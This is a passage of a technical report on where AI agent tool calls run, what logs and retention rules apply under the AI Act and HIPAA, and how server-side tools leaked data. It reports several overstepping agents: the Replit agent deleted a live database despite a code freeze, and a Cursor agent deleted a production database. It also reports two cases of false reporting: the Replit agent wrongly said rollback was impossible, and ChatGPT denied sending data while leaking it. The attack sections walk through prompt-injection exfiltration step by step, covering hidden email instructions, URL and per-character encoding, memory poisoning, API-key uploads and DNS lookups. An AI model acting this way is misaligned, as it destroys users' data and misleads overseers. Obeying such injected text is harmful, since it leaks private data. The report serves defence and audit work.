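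An earlier proposal, *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025), would have named the agent in the request for Alice's consent, so that she would approve a particular agent. It expired in February 2026. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft whose authors include employees of AWS and OpenAI, applies existing standards to agents. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has adopted the draft and continues the work under a new title. The text may still change a great deal, and it may never become a standard.

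The US standards agency NIST is also publishing a blog series on the subject, including Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). At the IETF's latest meeting, in San Francisco, participants discussed how to trace delegation between agents and whether an identifier should refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. Flanagan warns in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that better identification could harm users' privacy. If several services receive the same identifier for Alice's agent, they could combine their records and learn that she is looking for a new job or managing an illness. Flanagan notes that a service can often check that an agent has permission without learning who gave it. An investigator may need Alice's name after an incident, but that doesn't require every service to receive it with every call.

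## What records remain, and do they satisfy the rules?

The developer, the provider and the receiving service can each log the same tool call, but each log is first-hand evidence only of what that party's own machines did. The rest of the log repeats what other parties reported.

When the Norvale firm's assistant reads `planning/suppliers.docx` through a client-side tool, the provider can log the text that the application sent back, but it can't confirm that the text came from the file. When the provider runs a web search, the firm can log only the results the provider reports, so any page the provider left off the list would also be missing from the firm's log.

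In Claude Managed Agents, the event names in a session's history show who reported each result. Anthropic's *Reference* lists these types:

| Event | What ran | Who reported the result |
|---|---|---|
| `agent.tool_result` | A prebuilt tool, such as `bash`, in Anthropic's sandbox | Anthropic |
| `agent.mcp_tool_result` | A tool on an MCP server | Anthropic, passing on the server's answer |
| `user.custom_tool_result` | The developer's own tool | The developer's application |
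| `user.tool_result` | A prebuilt tool in a self-hosted sandbox | The customer's software |

An auditor who finds a `user.tool_result` event has only the customer's word for what the command printed, even if Anthropic supplied the history.

The history also records how the permission policy treated each call. If the server refuses a shell command under the `auto` policy, the event contains the command and an `evaluated_permission` field set to `deny`. A second field, `evaluation`, contains the policy that led to the refusal and a reason code.

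Anthropic documents two reason codes, `high_risk` for a refusal and `indeterminate` for a call that the server leaves to the application. An investigator therefore learns the verdict, but not why the server classified a command as high-risk.

If a call needs approval, its event has the value `ask`, and a separate `user.tool_confirmation` event records the answer. In Anthropic's examples, that second event identifies the call and gives the decision but doesn't name the person who made it. A developer who may have to prove that a person reviewed the call should log the reviewer's name in the application. The application also has to log its own decisions about custom tools, because events for those tools have neither permission field.

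### How long the provider keeps its copy

The table combines retention periods from Anthropic's *API and data retention* and from OpenAI's guide to API data.

| Record | Who keeps it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Response from OpenAI's Responses API, with `store` set to true or left out | OpenAI | At least 30 days |
| OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs | OpenAI | Usually up to 30 days |
| OpenAI Agents API session | OpenAI | Until the customer deletes it |
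| Files in a container that OpenAI hosts | OpenAI | Until the container expires or the customer deletes it |
| Claude Managed Agents session | Anthropic | Until the customer deletes it |
| Session in wholly self-hosted Managed Agents | Customer | As long as the customer chooses |
| Data in Anthropic's code execution containers | Anthropic | Up to 30 days |
| Conversations flagged by Anthropic's safety systems | Anthropic | Up to 2 years |

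Thirty days is short for an investigation. If the firm discovers in March that the assistant gave a wrong figure in January, OpenAI may already have deleted the response. A Managed Agents session would still exist, unless the customer had deleted it. Because customers can delete sessions, an outside auditor can't assume the stored sessions are complete.

Anthropic's policy for ordinary Messages API calls is harder to work out. According to its retention page, Anthropic doesn't keep prompts and outputs by default, but the same page describes 30-day retention as the "standard" setting in the account console. The page refers customers to a separate commercial policy for details, so a customer who needs a definite answer would need to check that policy and the contract.

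### Zero data retention

Zero data retention protects confidential data but removes the provider's record of the calls it ran. The firm may then have only the response its application saved, and no provider copy to check it against.

OpenAI advises developers to log the data they send to MCP servers. When a request sets `store=true`, OpenAI's API logs this data for 30 days. For customers with zero data retention, the API treats `store` as false even if the request sets it to true, so they have to keep their own logs. Several OpenAI features, including the Agents API, file storage and the document stores behind file search, are not eligible for zero data retention and may keep data even for these customers.

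Anthropic publishes a table of eligible features. Its main entries for tools are below, with a column for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

| Feature | Who runs the tool | Zero data retention | HIPAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bash`, text editor, memory, computer use | Developer | Eligible | Eligible |
| Browser use | Developer | Eligible | Not covered, but the API accepts it |
| Web search, basic version | Anthropic | Eligible | Eligible |
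| Web fetch, basic version | Anthropic | Eligible | Not eligible |
| Web search or fetch with dynamic filtering | Anthropic | Not eligible | Not eligible |
| Code execution | Anthropic | Not eligible | Not eligible |
| Programmatic tool calling | Developer, at the request of a program in Anthropic's container | Not eligible | Not eligible |
| MCP connector | The server's operator | Not eligible | Not eligible |
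| Managed Agents | Anthropic, the customer or an MCP server's operator | Not eligible, unless wholly self-hosted | Not eligible |

Client-side tools are eligible for zero data retention because Anthropic doesn't have to store anything to make them work. Anthropic runs basic web search, but it is eligible too because the API returns the results and keeps nothing. Code execution needs a container that lasts between requests, so Anthropic has to store its data temporarily.

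The API doesn't stop a customer with zero data retention from using an ineligible feature. A developer who switches to a version of web search with dynamic filtering, which relies on code execution, loses zero data retention for that data without an error. Anthropic says setting `allowed_callers` to `["direct"]` restores eligibility.

With programmatic tool calling, data from the developer's own tools, such as the expense lines in the travel-budget example, may also remain in Anthropic's container for up to 30 days.

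Retention also depends on the model. Claude Fable 5.2 and five related models require 30-day retention, and Anthropic offers them under zero data retention only with express authorization. A customer can turn on 30-day retention for one workspace (a subdivision of its account) and keep zero retention in the others.

Anthropic requires this retention to detect misuse, and it has begun to offer another way to detect it. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced on its *Articles* page that zero data retention with "Enterprise Frontier Safeguards" was in beta. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the data used for misuse detection can stay in the customer's cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys. The customer receives the alerts and has to staff the team that handles them. One version of OpenAI's "Private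 Safety Processing" also relies on storage the customer controls.

### What audit-log products include

Providers offer products that they describe as audit and compliance tools, but for applications that use an API key, these products mostly leave out tool calls.

Anthropic's *Compliance API* gives every customer who enables it an Activity Feed, a list of events such as the creation of a chat. Anthropic keeps these events for six years but starts recording them only when the customer first enables the API. According to Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration*, the Compliance API excludes prompts and model responses from applications that use an API key. Tool arguments are part of the model's response, and client-side tool results are part of the next prompt, so the Norvale firm would find neither in the Compliance API.

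Anthropic provides more detailed records to customers of Claude Enterprise, its product for large organizations. Transcripts of employees' sessions in Claude Code and in Cowork, an agent for office work, include the content of tool calls but leave out images, tool definitions and the configuration of MCP servers. An auditor could therefore see that the model called a tool named `read_drive_file`, but would need another source to learn which server ran it or how that server had described it.

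Customers who rely on the provider's archive also depend on the provider's later decisions about it. On 24 September 2026, Anthropic stopped returning file names and document titles in the Activity Feed, even for earlier events. Customers can still look up a name by its identifier, using a key with broader permissions, but this may not work for deleted files. Customers who exported the feed before that date still have the names.

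Customers also need to check their exports, because the Compliance API gives no total count or checksum. Anthropic advises them to log where each export started and ended and how many records it contained. It also recommends storing a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. The hash can show that a record is unchanged since export, but not that it was accurate when exported.

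Anthropic's *Access Transparency* explains that the service logs an event when an Anthropic employee manually views a customer's covered content, but not when safety classifiers or other automated systems process it.

OpenAI's audit log for API customers covers user actions and configuration changes, such as logins and new API keys. It can show who created the key an agent used, but it doesn't contain the agent's tool calls.

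On Amazon Bedrock, a customer may need to combine several logs. CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, records which identity called which AWS operation. It includes calls to Lambda functions only if the customer turns that on, and it omits the data passed to the function. Bedrock can also save full model requests and responses, but this is off by default. A test call would show whether they include a server-side tool's arguments and output. The Lambda function can write the most reliable record itself, because it receives the arguments and produces the result.

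### Tracing tool calls with OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. It represents a task as a trace made up of spans, each describing one timed operation. If every part of a system sends its spans to the same place, an investigator can follow a user's question from the application to the model and to the tools.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, which are still under development, define a span for running a tool, with the operation name `execute_tool`. The span can include the tool's name and the call's identifier. Arguments and results are optional because they may contain sensitive data. A field for the tool's type can distinguish a function that the client runs from an "extension" that runs on the agent's side, so the conventions can describe a call that the provider ran. However, some program still has to create the span.

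The library *OpenTelemetry instrumentation for the Anthropic Claude Agent SDK* creates these spans from hooks, which are pieces of code that run before and after each tool call. The hooks run in the developer's process, and the library records arguments and results only if the developer turns on `capture_content`. OpenClaw, an agent program, uses the same operation name for its tool spans.

Anthropic says Claude Code can be configured to pass a trace identifier to each shell command it runs. If the command produces its own spans, they appear inside Claude Code's span for that command. An investigator then has two linked records of the same action, one from the agent's software and one from the program it started.

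This method doesn't work when the provider runs a search during an API request, because only one long request is visible from the developer's process. A library could create a search span from the blocks in the response, but that span would be a copy of the provider's report, and its start and end times might be guesses.

The provider can create better spans because its own systems ran the search. On 14 October 2026, Anthropic launched a beta feature that sends traces to a destination the customer chooses. Some of the spans come from Anthropic's software library in the developer's application and others from the API. The announcement doesn't specify whether each server-side tool call gets its own span, but a developer could check by tracing a request that includes a search. After delivery, the receiving service's retention rules apply to the data.

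### Reconciling five attempts with three successes

xAI returns a `tool_calls` list of every attempted call and a `server_side_tool_usage` field that counts only the successful ones, by category. A hypothetical case shows what an investigator can learn from these figures and other logs.

The Norvale firm gives a Grok model web search and access to the firm's own MCP server for the shared drive. The model makes five calls:

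| Call in `tool_calls` | Log of the service that received it |
|---|---|
| 1. Search for "Norvale revenue 2025" | Not available to the firm |
| 2. Open Norvale's results page | Norvale's website: page sent |
| 3. Open an old address for the annual report | Norvale's website: page not found |
| 4. Read `planning/suppliers.docx` | Firm's drive server: file sent |
| 5. Read `planning/contracts.docx` | Firm's drive server: connection lost while sending the file |

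xAI's count of successful calls is:

```python
{'SERVER_SIDE_TOOL_WEB_SEARCH': 2, 'SERVER_SIDE_TOOL_MCP': 1}
```

xAI counts searching and opening pages under the same category, so two of the three web calls succeeded, as did one of the two drive calls. The count doesn't identify the failures. Any of the three web calls could be the one that failed, and either of the two drive calls, which leaves six possible combinations.

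The developer's log contains the five calls and the count. The developer can use it to prove what xAI reported, but not that any request reached the drive or the website. If the developer had also requested the tool outputs, those would probably show which calls failed.

The drive server's log is a first-hand record of what the server received and sent. It shows that the model's failed drive call was for `contracts.docx`, and that part of the file had left the server before the connection broke. An investigator who relied on xAI's count would conclude that the firm had disclosed only one file, but it had also disclosed at least part of another. The website's log would identify the failed web call, but the firm would have to ask Norvale for it. The firm may also have to match the entries by time and content, because the services may not have received xAI's call identifiers.

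A failed call can still do harm. A prompt injection could lead the model to request a URL on an attacker's site with a customer's email address in it. The attacker would get the address even if the site returned an error and xAI, presumably, counted the call as failed. But a call that failed because its arguments were malformed may never have left xAI's systems.

An invoice is a poor substitute for these logs, because xAI doesn't charge for failed calls. Since 21 September 2026 it has also billed searches of X by the number of posts and user profiles fetched, so those charges no longer show how many searches the model made.

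If the firm's application had made the same five calls through client-side tools, it could have logged each request and error directly, including the broken connection. xAI would then have known only what the application sent it.

### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, which include systems for selecting job applicants. An assistant that looks up a supplier's revenue would probably not count as high-risk. Suppose instead that a software firm sells an assistant that ranks job applicants, using tools to read CVs and search the web.

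The Act calls the software firm the "provider", because it puts the system on the market under its own name, and calls the employer that uses the assistant the "deployer". Anthropic or OpenAI would be a supplier to the software firm.

Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, so it doesn't settle whether a recruitment assistant must log tool arguments and results.

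The article's purpose suggests that it often should. Suppose a web search returns a news story about someone else with an applicant's name, and the assistant ranks the applicant lower as a result. To discover the error, the software firm needs to know what the model searched for and what it read. With Anthropic's basic web search, the firm has the query and the page addresses, but most of the text is encrypted. That may be enough only if the story is still online.

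Article 19 requires the software firm to keep the logs "to the extent such logs are under their control", and Article 26(6) requires the same of the employer. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

The software firm clearly controls the API responses it saves and the logs its application writes for client-side calls, at least if the application runs on its servers. It doesn't control the model company's internal logs, and it can't keep records it never receives. It is less clear whether the firm controls details it could have requested but didn't, such as the passages OpenAI's file search retrieved. Arguing that it never controlled them would be a weak defence, because Article 12 has no exception for logs outside the firm's control. A firm that chooses a tool that doesn't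 show its results still has to show that its system can record the relevant events.

Article 25(4) requires the maker of a high-risk system and a company that supplies tools or services for it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply with the Act. The software firm could use this agreement to ask the model company for better records of server-side calls.

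OpenAI promises to store responses for only 30 days, so the software firm has to export the records to meet the six-month minimum. A Managed Agents session lasts long enough if nobody deletes it. The firm can also comply under zero data retention if it saves its own logs.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

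### HIPAA and health data

HIPAA's Security Rule covers US health care providers, insurers and the companies that handle health data for them. Its audit-control standard, 45 CFR 164.312(b), requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic health information. Like the AI Act, it doesn't list the fields a log must contain. Section 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D) also requires organizations to review these records regularly.

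Before sending patient data to a model company, the hospital also needs to sign a contract with it, a business associate agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers only some features, and its API returns a 400 error for most of the others. A hospital could give its assistant a client-side tool for reading patient records, but couldn't connect the same records through Anthropic's MCP connector or use Managed Agents. These restrictions favour client-side tools, which also let the hospital log each access itself.

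The automatic check misses the browser use tool, so the API accepts requests that include it even though Anthropic's HIPAA arrangement doesn't cover it. Anthropic also warns against putting patient data in the definitions of tools that set `strict: true`, because the API caches those definitions separately, without the protection it gives to prompts. If a definition listed patients' names as the permitted values of an argument, the API would cache the names without that protection.

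Anthropic's basic web search is eligible for HIPAA use. OpenAI's agreement excludes searches of the live web, but can cover searches of cached pages if the developer sets `external_web_access` to false and the customer has zero data retention. OpenAI's older `web_search_preview` tool ignores this setting and searches the live web, so a hospital using that tool could have a configuration that appears to comply while its assistant sends queries the agreement doesn't cover.

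If a feature is eligible, the model company will handle the data under the agreement, but it may not keep the log the hospital needs. For example, Anthropic lets HIPAA customers export OpenTelemetry metadata, which may not show which patient's record a tool opened. The hospital can log this in the tool's own code. HIPAA requires organizations to keep certain documentation for six years, but the Security Rule doesn't expressly apply this period to every audit log, so the hospital has to decide how long to keep its audit logs.

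### Data residency and the MCP server

Data residency is a commitment to store data, and sometimes to process it, in a particular region. Suppose the Norvale firm is in France and chooses OpenAI's European region. OpenAI then runs the model and stores the firm's content in Europe, but its commitment doesn't cover the data an MCP server receives. If the drive's MCP server is in Virginia, the arguments of each call go to Virginia, and the server's operator decides where to store them and for how long.

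The response in the developer's log shows which server received the arguments, but not where the operator put them afterwards. The firm has to specify in its contract with the operator where they may go. If the arguments contain personal data, the firm also has to comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts transfers of such data to other countries.

OpenAI offers both regional storage and regional processing in the United States and Europe. In the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan and several other countries, it offers only regional storage, so it may process content elsewhere and keep it there temporarily. OpenAI's commitment to keep data in a region excludes "system data", which includes account details, usage statistics and the schemas that developers supply for structured output.

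The developer chooses where a client-side tool runs. If the French firm runs its application on a server in Virginia, the drive's documents pass through Virginia before they reach OpenAI's European systems. OpenAI's data residency terms exclude transfers caused by the location of the customer's own machines.

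## What happened when server-side tools leaked data?

A tool that runs on the provider's servers can send a company's data to an outsider without touching the company's network. The best-documented case is ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT that the security company Radware demonstrated in 2025. Radware contrasts it with EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed the same year, in which the data left through the user's browser. OpenAI and Microsoft built these applications themselves, so in both cases there is no separate developer between provider and customer.

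### ShadowLeak

Deep Research is a ChatGPT feature that spends 5 to 30 minutes reading sources on a topic and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail and other services. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on a user who has given the agent access to both Gmail and the web:

1. The attacker sends the user an email that contains instructions for the agent, hidden by formatting such as white text on a white background.
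2. The user asks Deep Research for a report on the day's emails. The user doesn't have to open the attacker's email or click on anything.
3. The agent reads the mailbox through the Gmail connector. It finds the attacker's email and, in Radware's test, a message from the HR department with an employee's full name and address.
4. The agent follows the hidden instructions. It encodes the name and address as a string of characters and adds the string to a web address on the attacker's server.
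5. The agent opens that web address with its browsing tool. The request travels from OpenAI's machines to the attacker's server, where the attacker reads the string in the log and decodes it.

The agent didn't need a tool for sending data, because it could leak data just by opening a web address, as in OpenAI's example of the customer email address.

OpenAI's safeguards stopped Radware's early attempts. The agent refused plain requests to send out personal data, and it sometimes searched the web for a suspicious URL instead of opening it. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), a shorter threat advisory, reports that a simple version of the attack succeeded roughly half the time. The final version worked every time in repeated tests, though Radware doesn't say how many it ran. Much of the improvement came from having the model encode the data before it called the browsing tool. The software that sent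 the request therefore handled a seemingly meaningless string, and a filter looking for names and addresses at that point would have found none.

Radware reported the flaw through the bug-reporting platform Bugcrowd on 18 June 2025 and sent a more reliable version of the attack the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware published its findings on 18 September. It saw no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. Radware also confirmed to SecurityWeek that the attack no longer works (*ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack*).

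### EchoLeak

EchoLeak also began with an email. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions with material from their mailboxes, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, exploited this. If Copilot retrieved the attacker's email while answering a question, instructions in the email led it to write the most sensitive information in its context into the address of an image, which it then included in its answer.

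Browsers load images automatically, so the employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft had restricted Copilot's page to loading images from a list of approved hosts, and the attacker's server wasn't on the list. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any web address passed to it. The employee's browser therefore sent the Teams service a request containing the attacker's address and the stolen data, and the service contacted the attacker's server.

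For this reason, "client-side" describes EchoLeak only in part. The employee's browser started the leak, but a Microsoft server completed it.

According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Customers didn't have to do anything, and Microsoft found no evidence that attackers had used the flaw. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

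### Who could have seen each leak?

| Observer | ShadowLeak | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| User | The finished report, with no sign of the leak | An answer with what looked like a broken image or link |
| Customer's network tools | The employee's connection to ChatGPT, but no request to the attacker's site | A request from the employee's browser to Microsoft Teams, with the attacker's address and the data inside it |
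| Provider | The email, the agent's tool calls and the request to the attacker's site | The email, Copilot's answer and the request that the Teams service passed on |
| Attacker's site | A request from OpenAI's machines, with the data in the address | A request from Microsoft's servers or the employee's network address, with the data in the address |

Users had few signs of a leak in either case. Few people would report a broken image, and EchoLeak's instructions also told Copilot not to mention the email. Radware says that ChatGPT displayed nothing about the ShadowLeak leak, yet Radware's researchers refined the attack by reading the parts of the agent's reasoning that ChatGPT showed at the time. A user who read the same text closely might have noticed something odd, but Radware doesn't report whether the attacker's address appeared there.

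An employee's browser on a company network makes its requests through that network, so a company that decrypts and logs web traffic could later find the EchoLeak request and read its contents. Tools that record only host names would show a visit to Microsoft Teams, which is ordinary office traffic. In ShadowLeak, no such request existed on the customer's side, and Radware's advisory concludes that the customer has "no forensic evidence to analyze at the organization's boundary". The attacker's email would still be in the mailbox, though, unless someone had deleted it. An investigator who found it could learn what the attacker wanted and where the data was supposed to go, but not whether the agent had sent it.

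The provider row lists what passed through each company's systems, though the company may not have noticed or kept all of it. Besides the attacker, only OpenAI could have confirmed a ShadowLeak request from its own records.

### Are service-side leaks more dangerous?

Radware considers service-side leaks more dangerous than client-side ones, and "harder to mitigate". It has a commercial interest in saying so, because it sells protection for AI agents, and its ShadowLeak report invites readers to join a private beta of the product. Aim also sells this kind of protection, and Ravia's report recommends it. Radware's claim is still partly right.

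Radware's best argument is that the customer's own defences can't block the request. ShadowLeak would have worked even if a company had banned every unknown website on its network. The EchoLeak request did cross the customer's network, but this didn't help much. Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. A company would have had to block or closely inspect traffic to a Microsoft service that its employees used every day. So when a request starts on the customer's side, the customer has a better chance of investigating the leak, but only sometimes a chance of stopping it.

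Radware also found that the agent could send data to almost any address, whereas ChatGPT restricted the addresses of images it displayed. OpenAI had added the image check in December 2023, after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that images could leak data, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red. The browsing tool in Deep Research had no comparable check when Radware tested it. This was a serious weakness, but it didn't result from where the tool ran, since OpenAI controlled both image display and browsing.

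Server-side leaks are "harder to mitigate" only for the customer. OpenAI protected every Deep Research user at once when it changed its servers in August 2025, and Microsoft did the same for Copilot in May. A flaw in software that customers run themselves would have stayed open at each company until someone there installed an update. But all the customers were also exposed at once, and none of them could speed up the fix. OpenAI's fix came about seven weeks after Radware's report, and Microsoft's took about four months.

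Radware mainly recommends monitoring the agent continuously and comparing what it does with what the user asked for. This is sensible, but it requires a record of the agent's actions. Radware says the customer had no such record for ShadowLeak, so a monitoring product could have caught the leak only with OpenAI's cooperation. Radware also suggests stripping hidden text from emails before the agent reads them. Customers who control their mail system can do this without the provider's help, but Radware concedes that it is much less effective.

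On balance, customers have a harder time detecting a service-side leak and depend more on the provider to fix it. Whether it is also more dangerous depends on how well the provider restricts its own tools.

### ZombieAgent and the limits of the first fix

OpenAI responded to attacks like ShadowLeak by stopping ChatGPT from changing web addresses. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, ChatGPT would open an address only in the exact form it was given, and would not add anything to it even when told to. The agent could no longer attach an employee's name to the attacker's address.

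Radware got around this by supplying a complete address for each letter and digit. Suppose the attacker wants the figure 412 from the Norvale firm's planning document. The agent opens the attacker's pages for "4", "1" and "2", in that order. It hasn't changed any of the addresses, but the order of the visits in the attacker's log shows the figure. Radware added numbered versions of each address so that the log would show each character's position even if requests arrived out of order.

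The attack could also persist across conversations through ChatGPT's memory, where it stores notes about a user. OpenAI had tried to keep attackers out of memory by preventing ChatGPT from using it after a connector in the same chat. Radware found that ChatGPT could still use memory first and then a connector. A malicious file that the user shared could plant instructions in memory. In later chats, ChatGPT read the memory first, fetched the attacker's email through the Gmail connector and leaked data before it answered the user.

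Radware reported these flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. Radware doesn't explain what the fix changed. In January 2026, OpenAI described its current approach to web addresses in a post that doesn't mention ZombieAgent.

### Leaks through permitted channels

A third case involves code rather than browsing. In the Claude app, Claude can run code in a sandbox, and on certain plans the sandbox had network access by default. The default setting, "Package managers only", limited the sandbox to a short list of sites used to install software. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, published in October 2025, points out that the list also included `api.anthropic.com`, the address of Anthropic's API.

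Rehberger built an attack on this, in which the user asks Claude to summarize a document that contains hidden instructions. The instructions make Claude copy the user's last conversation into a file and run a short program that uploads the file to Anthropic's file storage. The program uses the attacker's API key, so the file goes to the attacker's account, where the attacker can download it. Each upload could hold up to 30 MB, far more than fits in a web address.

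A network log would have shown a sandbox at Anthropic contacting Anthropic, which probably would not have looked suspicious. Because Anthropic also received the data, it could in principle have compared the sandbox's user with the API key's owner and seen that they were different people. Rehberger's proposed fix would require the two to match by letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

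Anthropic closed Rehberger's report of 25 October within an hour, saying that it concerned the model's safety and was therefore out of scope. On 30 October it said that such flaws were in scope and that closing the report had been a mistake in its process. Rehberger's post records this change but no technical fix. In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor used the same permitted address to take confidential files from a folder that a user had connected to Claude Cowork. On 14 January, Willison (2026) summarized the attack in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*.

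ChatGPT's code sandbox, which was supposed to have no internet access, had an even less visible channel. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) found that the sandbox blocked web requests but could still look up domain names. The domain name system (DNS) passes each lookup to a server chosen by the domain's owner. If a program looks up `412.attacker.example`, the owner of `attacker.example` learns the number 412, even if the program never connects to the site.

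This attack started with a malicious prompt that the user pasted into the chat, or with a customized version of ChatGPT the attacker had built. In one demonstration, a user uploaded laboratory results and asked ChatGPT whether it had sent the data anywhere. ChatGPT said no, while Check Point's server was receiving the patient's name and the medical assessment. Check Point suggests that the model didn't treat the lookups as a data transfer because it operated as if the sandbox couldn't send data out. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished deploying its fix on 20 February 2026. Check Point doesn't describe the fix.

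### Restricting the addresses a tool may open

In each of these attacks, hidden instructions got past the provider's safeguards and influenced the model. Providers can instead assume that some instructions will get through and limit where the model's tools can send data, at several levels of strictness.

The simplest limit is a list of permitted domains, such as Anthropic's `allowed_domains` setting, but attackers can still extract data through services on those domains. EchoLeak used a Teams service that fetched other addresses, and the Claude attack used an API that anyone with a key could use. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a check on the first domain can miss the real destination. OpenAI also worries that a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would stop reading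 them.

OpenAI therefore checks the whole address. It runs a crawler that records pages on the public web and has no access to users' conversations. The agent may open an address automatically if the crawler has already recorded that exact address. Otherwise, ChatGPT tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* says the mechanism also covers searches and page visits in Deep Research.

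This check would have stopped ShadowLeak, because no public page would have linked to an address containing that employee's encoded details. It is weaker against ZombieAgent's method. An attacker can publish ordinary pages, wait for the crawler to record them, and assign a letter or digit to each. Covering all 26 letters and 10 digits takes only 36 pages, and many blogs already have that many. Rehberger described this trick in 2023 and writes that OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges it.

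Rehberger suggests preventing the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, or having it reuse a stored copy of the page. An attacker could respond by using a separate set of pages for each position in the text, as Radware did. A text of 20 characters would then need 20 × 36 = 720 recorded pages, which is more work but still possible. Rehberger calls OpenAI's check a significant improvement, but sees another risk that the company will apply it inconsistently, since its earlier image check was missing from the ChatGPT apps for macOS and iOS.

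The strictest option is to send no live requests. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's browsing to cached pages, which are copies OpenAI has already stored. Reading a copy sends no request to the attacker's server, so the agent can't leak data through the page's address. But search results may be old or missing, and the setting disables Deep Research. OpenAI doesn't promise complete protection, because data could still leave through connected apps, and the setting doesn't affect network access in Codex. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed Lockdown Mode when it reached personal accounts in June.

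### Splitting public and private work

Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". ShadowLeak had all three in a single run: the mailbox, the attacker's email and the browsing tool. OpenAI advises splitting public research and private lookups into two requests. Hidden instructions in the mailbox could still spoil the answer, but the model would have no web tool to open the attacker's page while it was reading the mailbox.

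For the split to work, the public request should come first, since the private request's output could otherwise end up in a web search. The second request also has to start a new conversation. If the developer continues from the first response's identifier, the provider gives the model the earlier conversation, including any hidden instructions from the web pages. If only Norvale's revenue figure passes between the two requests, a program can check that it is a number.

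The application must also be careful about how it displays the final answer. When Aim attacked Copilot, Copilot could reach only the organization's own resources, but the data still leaked through an image. If the Norvale firm's application displays answers as web pages and loads any images they contain, its second request could leak data the same way, even without a web tool. OpenAI warns developers about image addresses from connectors and MCP servers, and advises them to embed only those from domains they trust. An application that needs only text can leave images out.

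Splitting is harder when the public questions depend on the private data. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to find every supplier mentioned in the firm's emails and check each one's latest results online. The web searches have to include names taken from the emails. The application could check each name against the firm's list of suppliers and pass on only the matches, so that the searches would reveal only the firm's interest in those suppliers. This works when the developer knows the task's steps in advance. But Deep Research chooses each step based on what it has just read, so a strict split would make it much less useful.

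## What goes wrong when the tool runs on the customer's side?

A shell command on a developer's laptop can normally do whatever the developer can do there. It can read saved passwords, change files in other projects and connect to servers on the office network. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) points out that a coding agent inherits these privileges from the person who starts it.

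Client-side execution lets the developer restrict all this, but the developer has to set up the restrictions. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares the controls of four providers, notes that Anthropic leaves customers to sandbox its `bash` and text editor tools. For computer use, Anthropic publishes a sample setup with a Docker container, but the customer has to run it.

Finished coding agents also vary. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven such agents, found that OpenCode has no isolation enforced by the operating system and by default allows any action inside the project folder. OpenCode prompts the user before going outside that folder or reading `.env` files, where programmers often keep secrets. The study describes this as the opposite of Codex's default, so a user who switches from Codex to OpenCode may lose protection without noticing.

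### Agents with access to live data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building a web app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes the code. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had worked with the agent for nine days on an app for a database of business contacts, and had told it to make no more changes to the code. The agent then deleted the live database and told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. In a post of 18 July, which LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked.

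Lemkin had nowhere to put a check, because the app, the database and the agent all ran on Replit's platform. Replit, the developer here, could have stopped the deletion. The freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and the agent could still write to the production database, which held the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on 20 July that the deletion "should never be possible". Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones. It also improved its rollback system and developed a planning-only mode, Fortune (2025) reported.

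A case from 2026 is more instructive, because the agent ran on the customer's own machine and both the customer and the hosting company published accounts. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, a coding agent deleted its production database. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder describes the sequence in Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*:

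1. The agent was working in staging, a test version of the system, when it found that its credentials didn't match.
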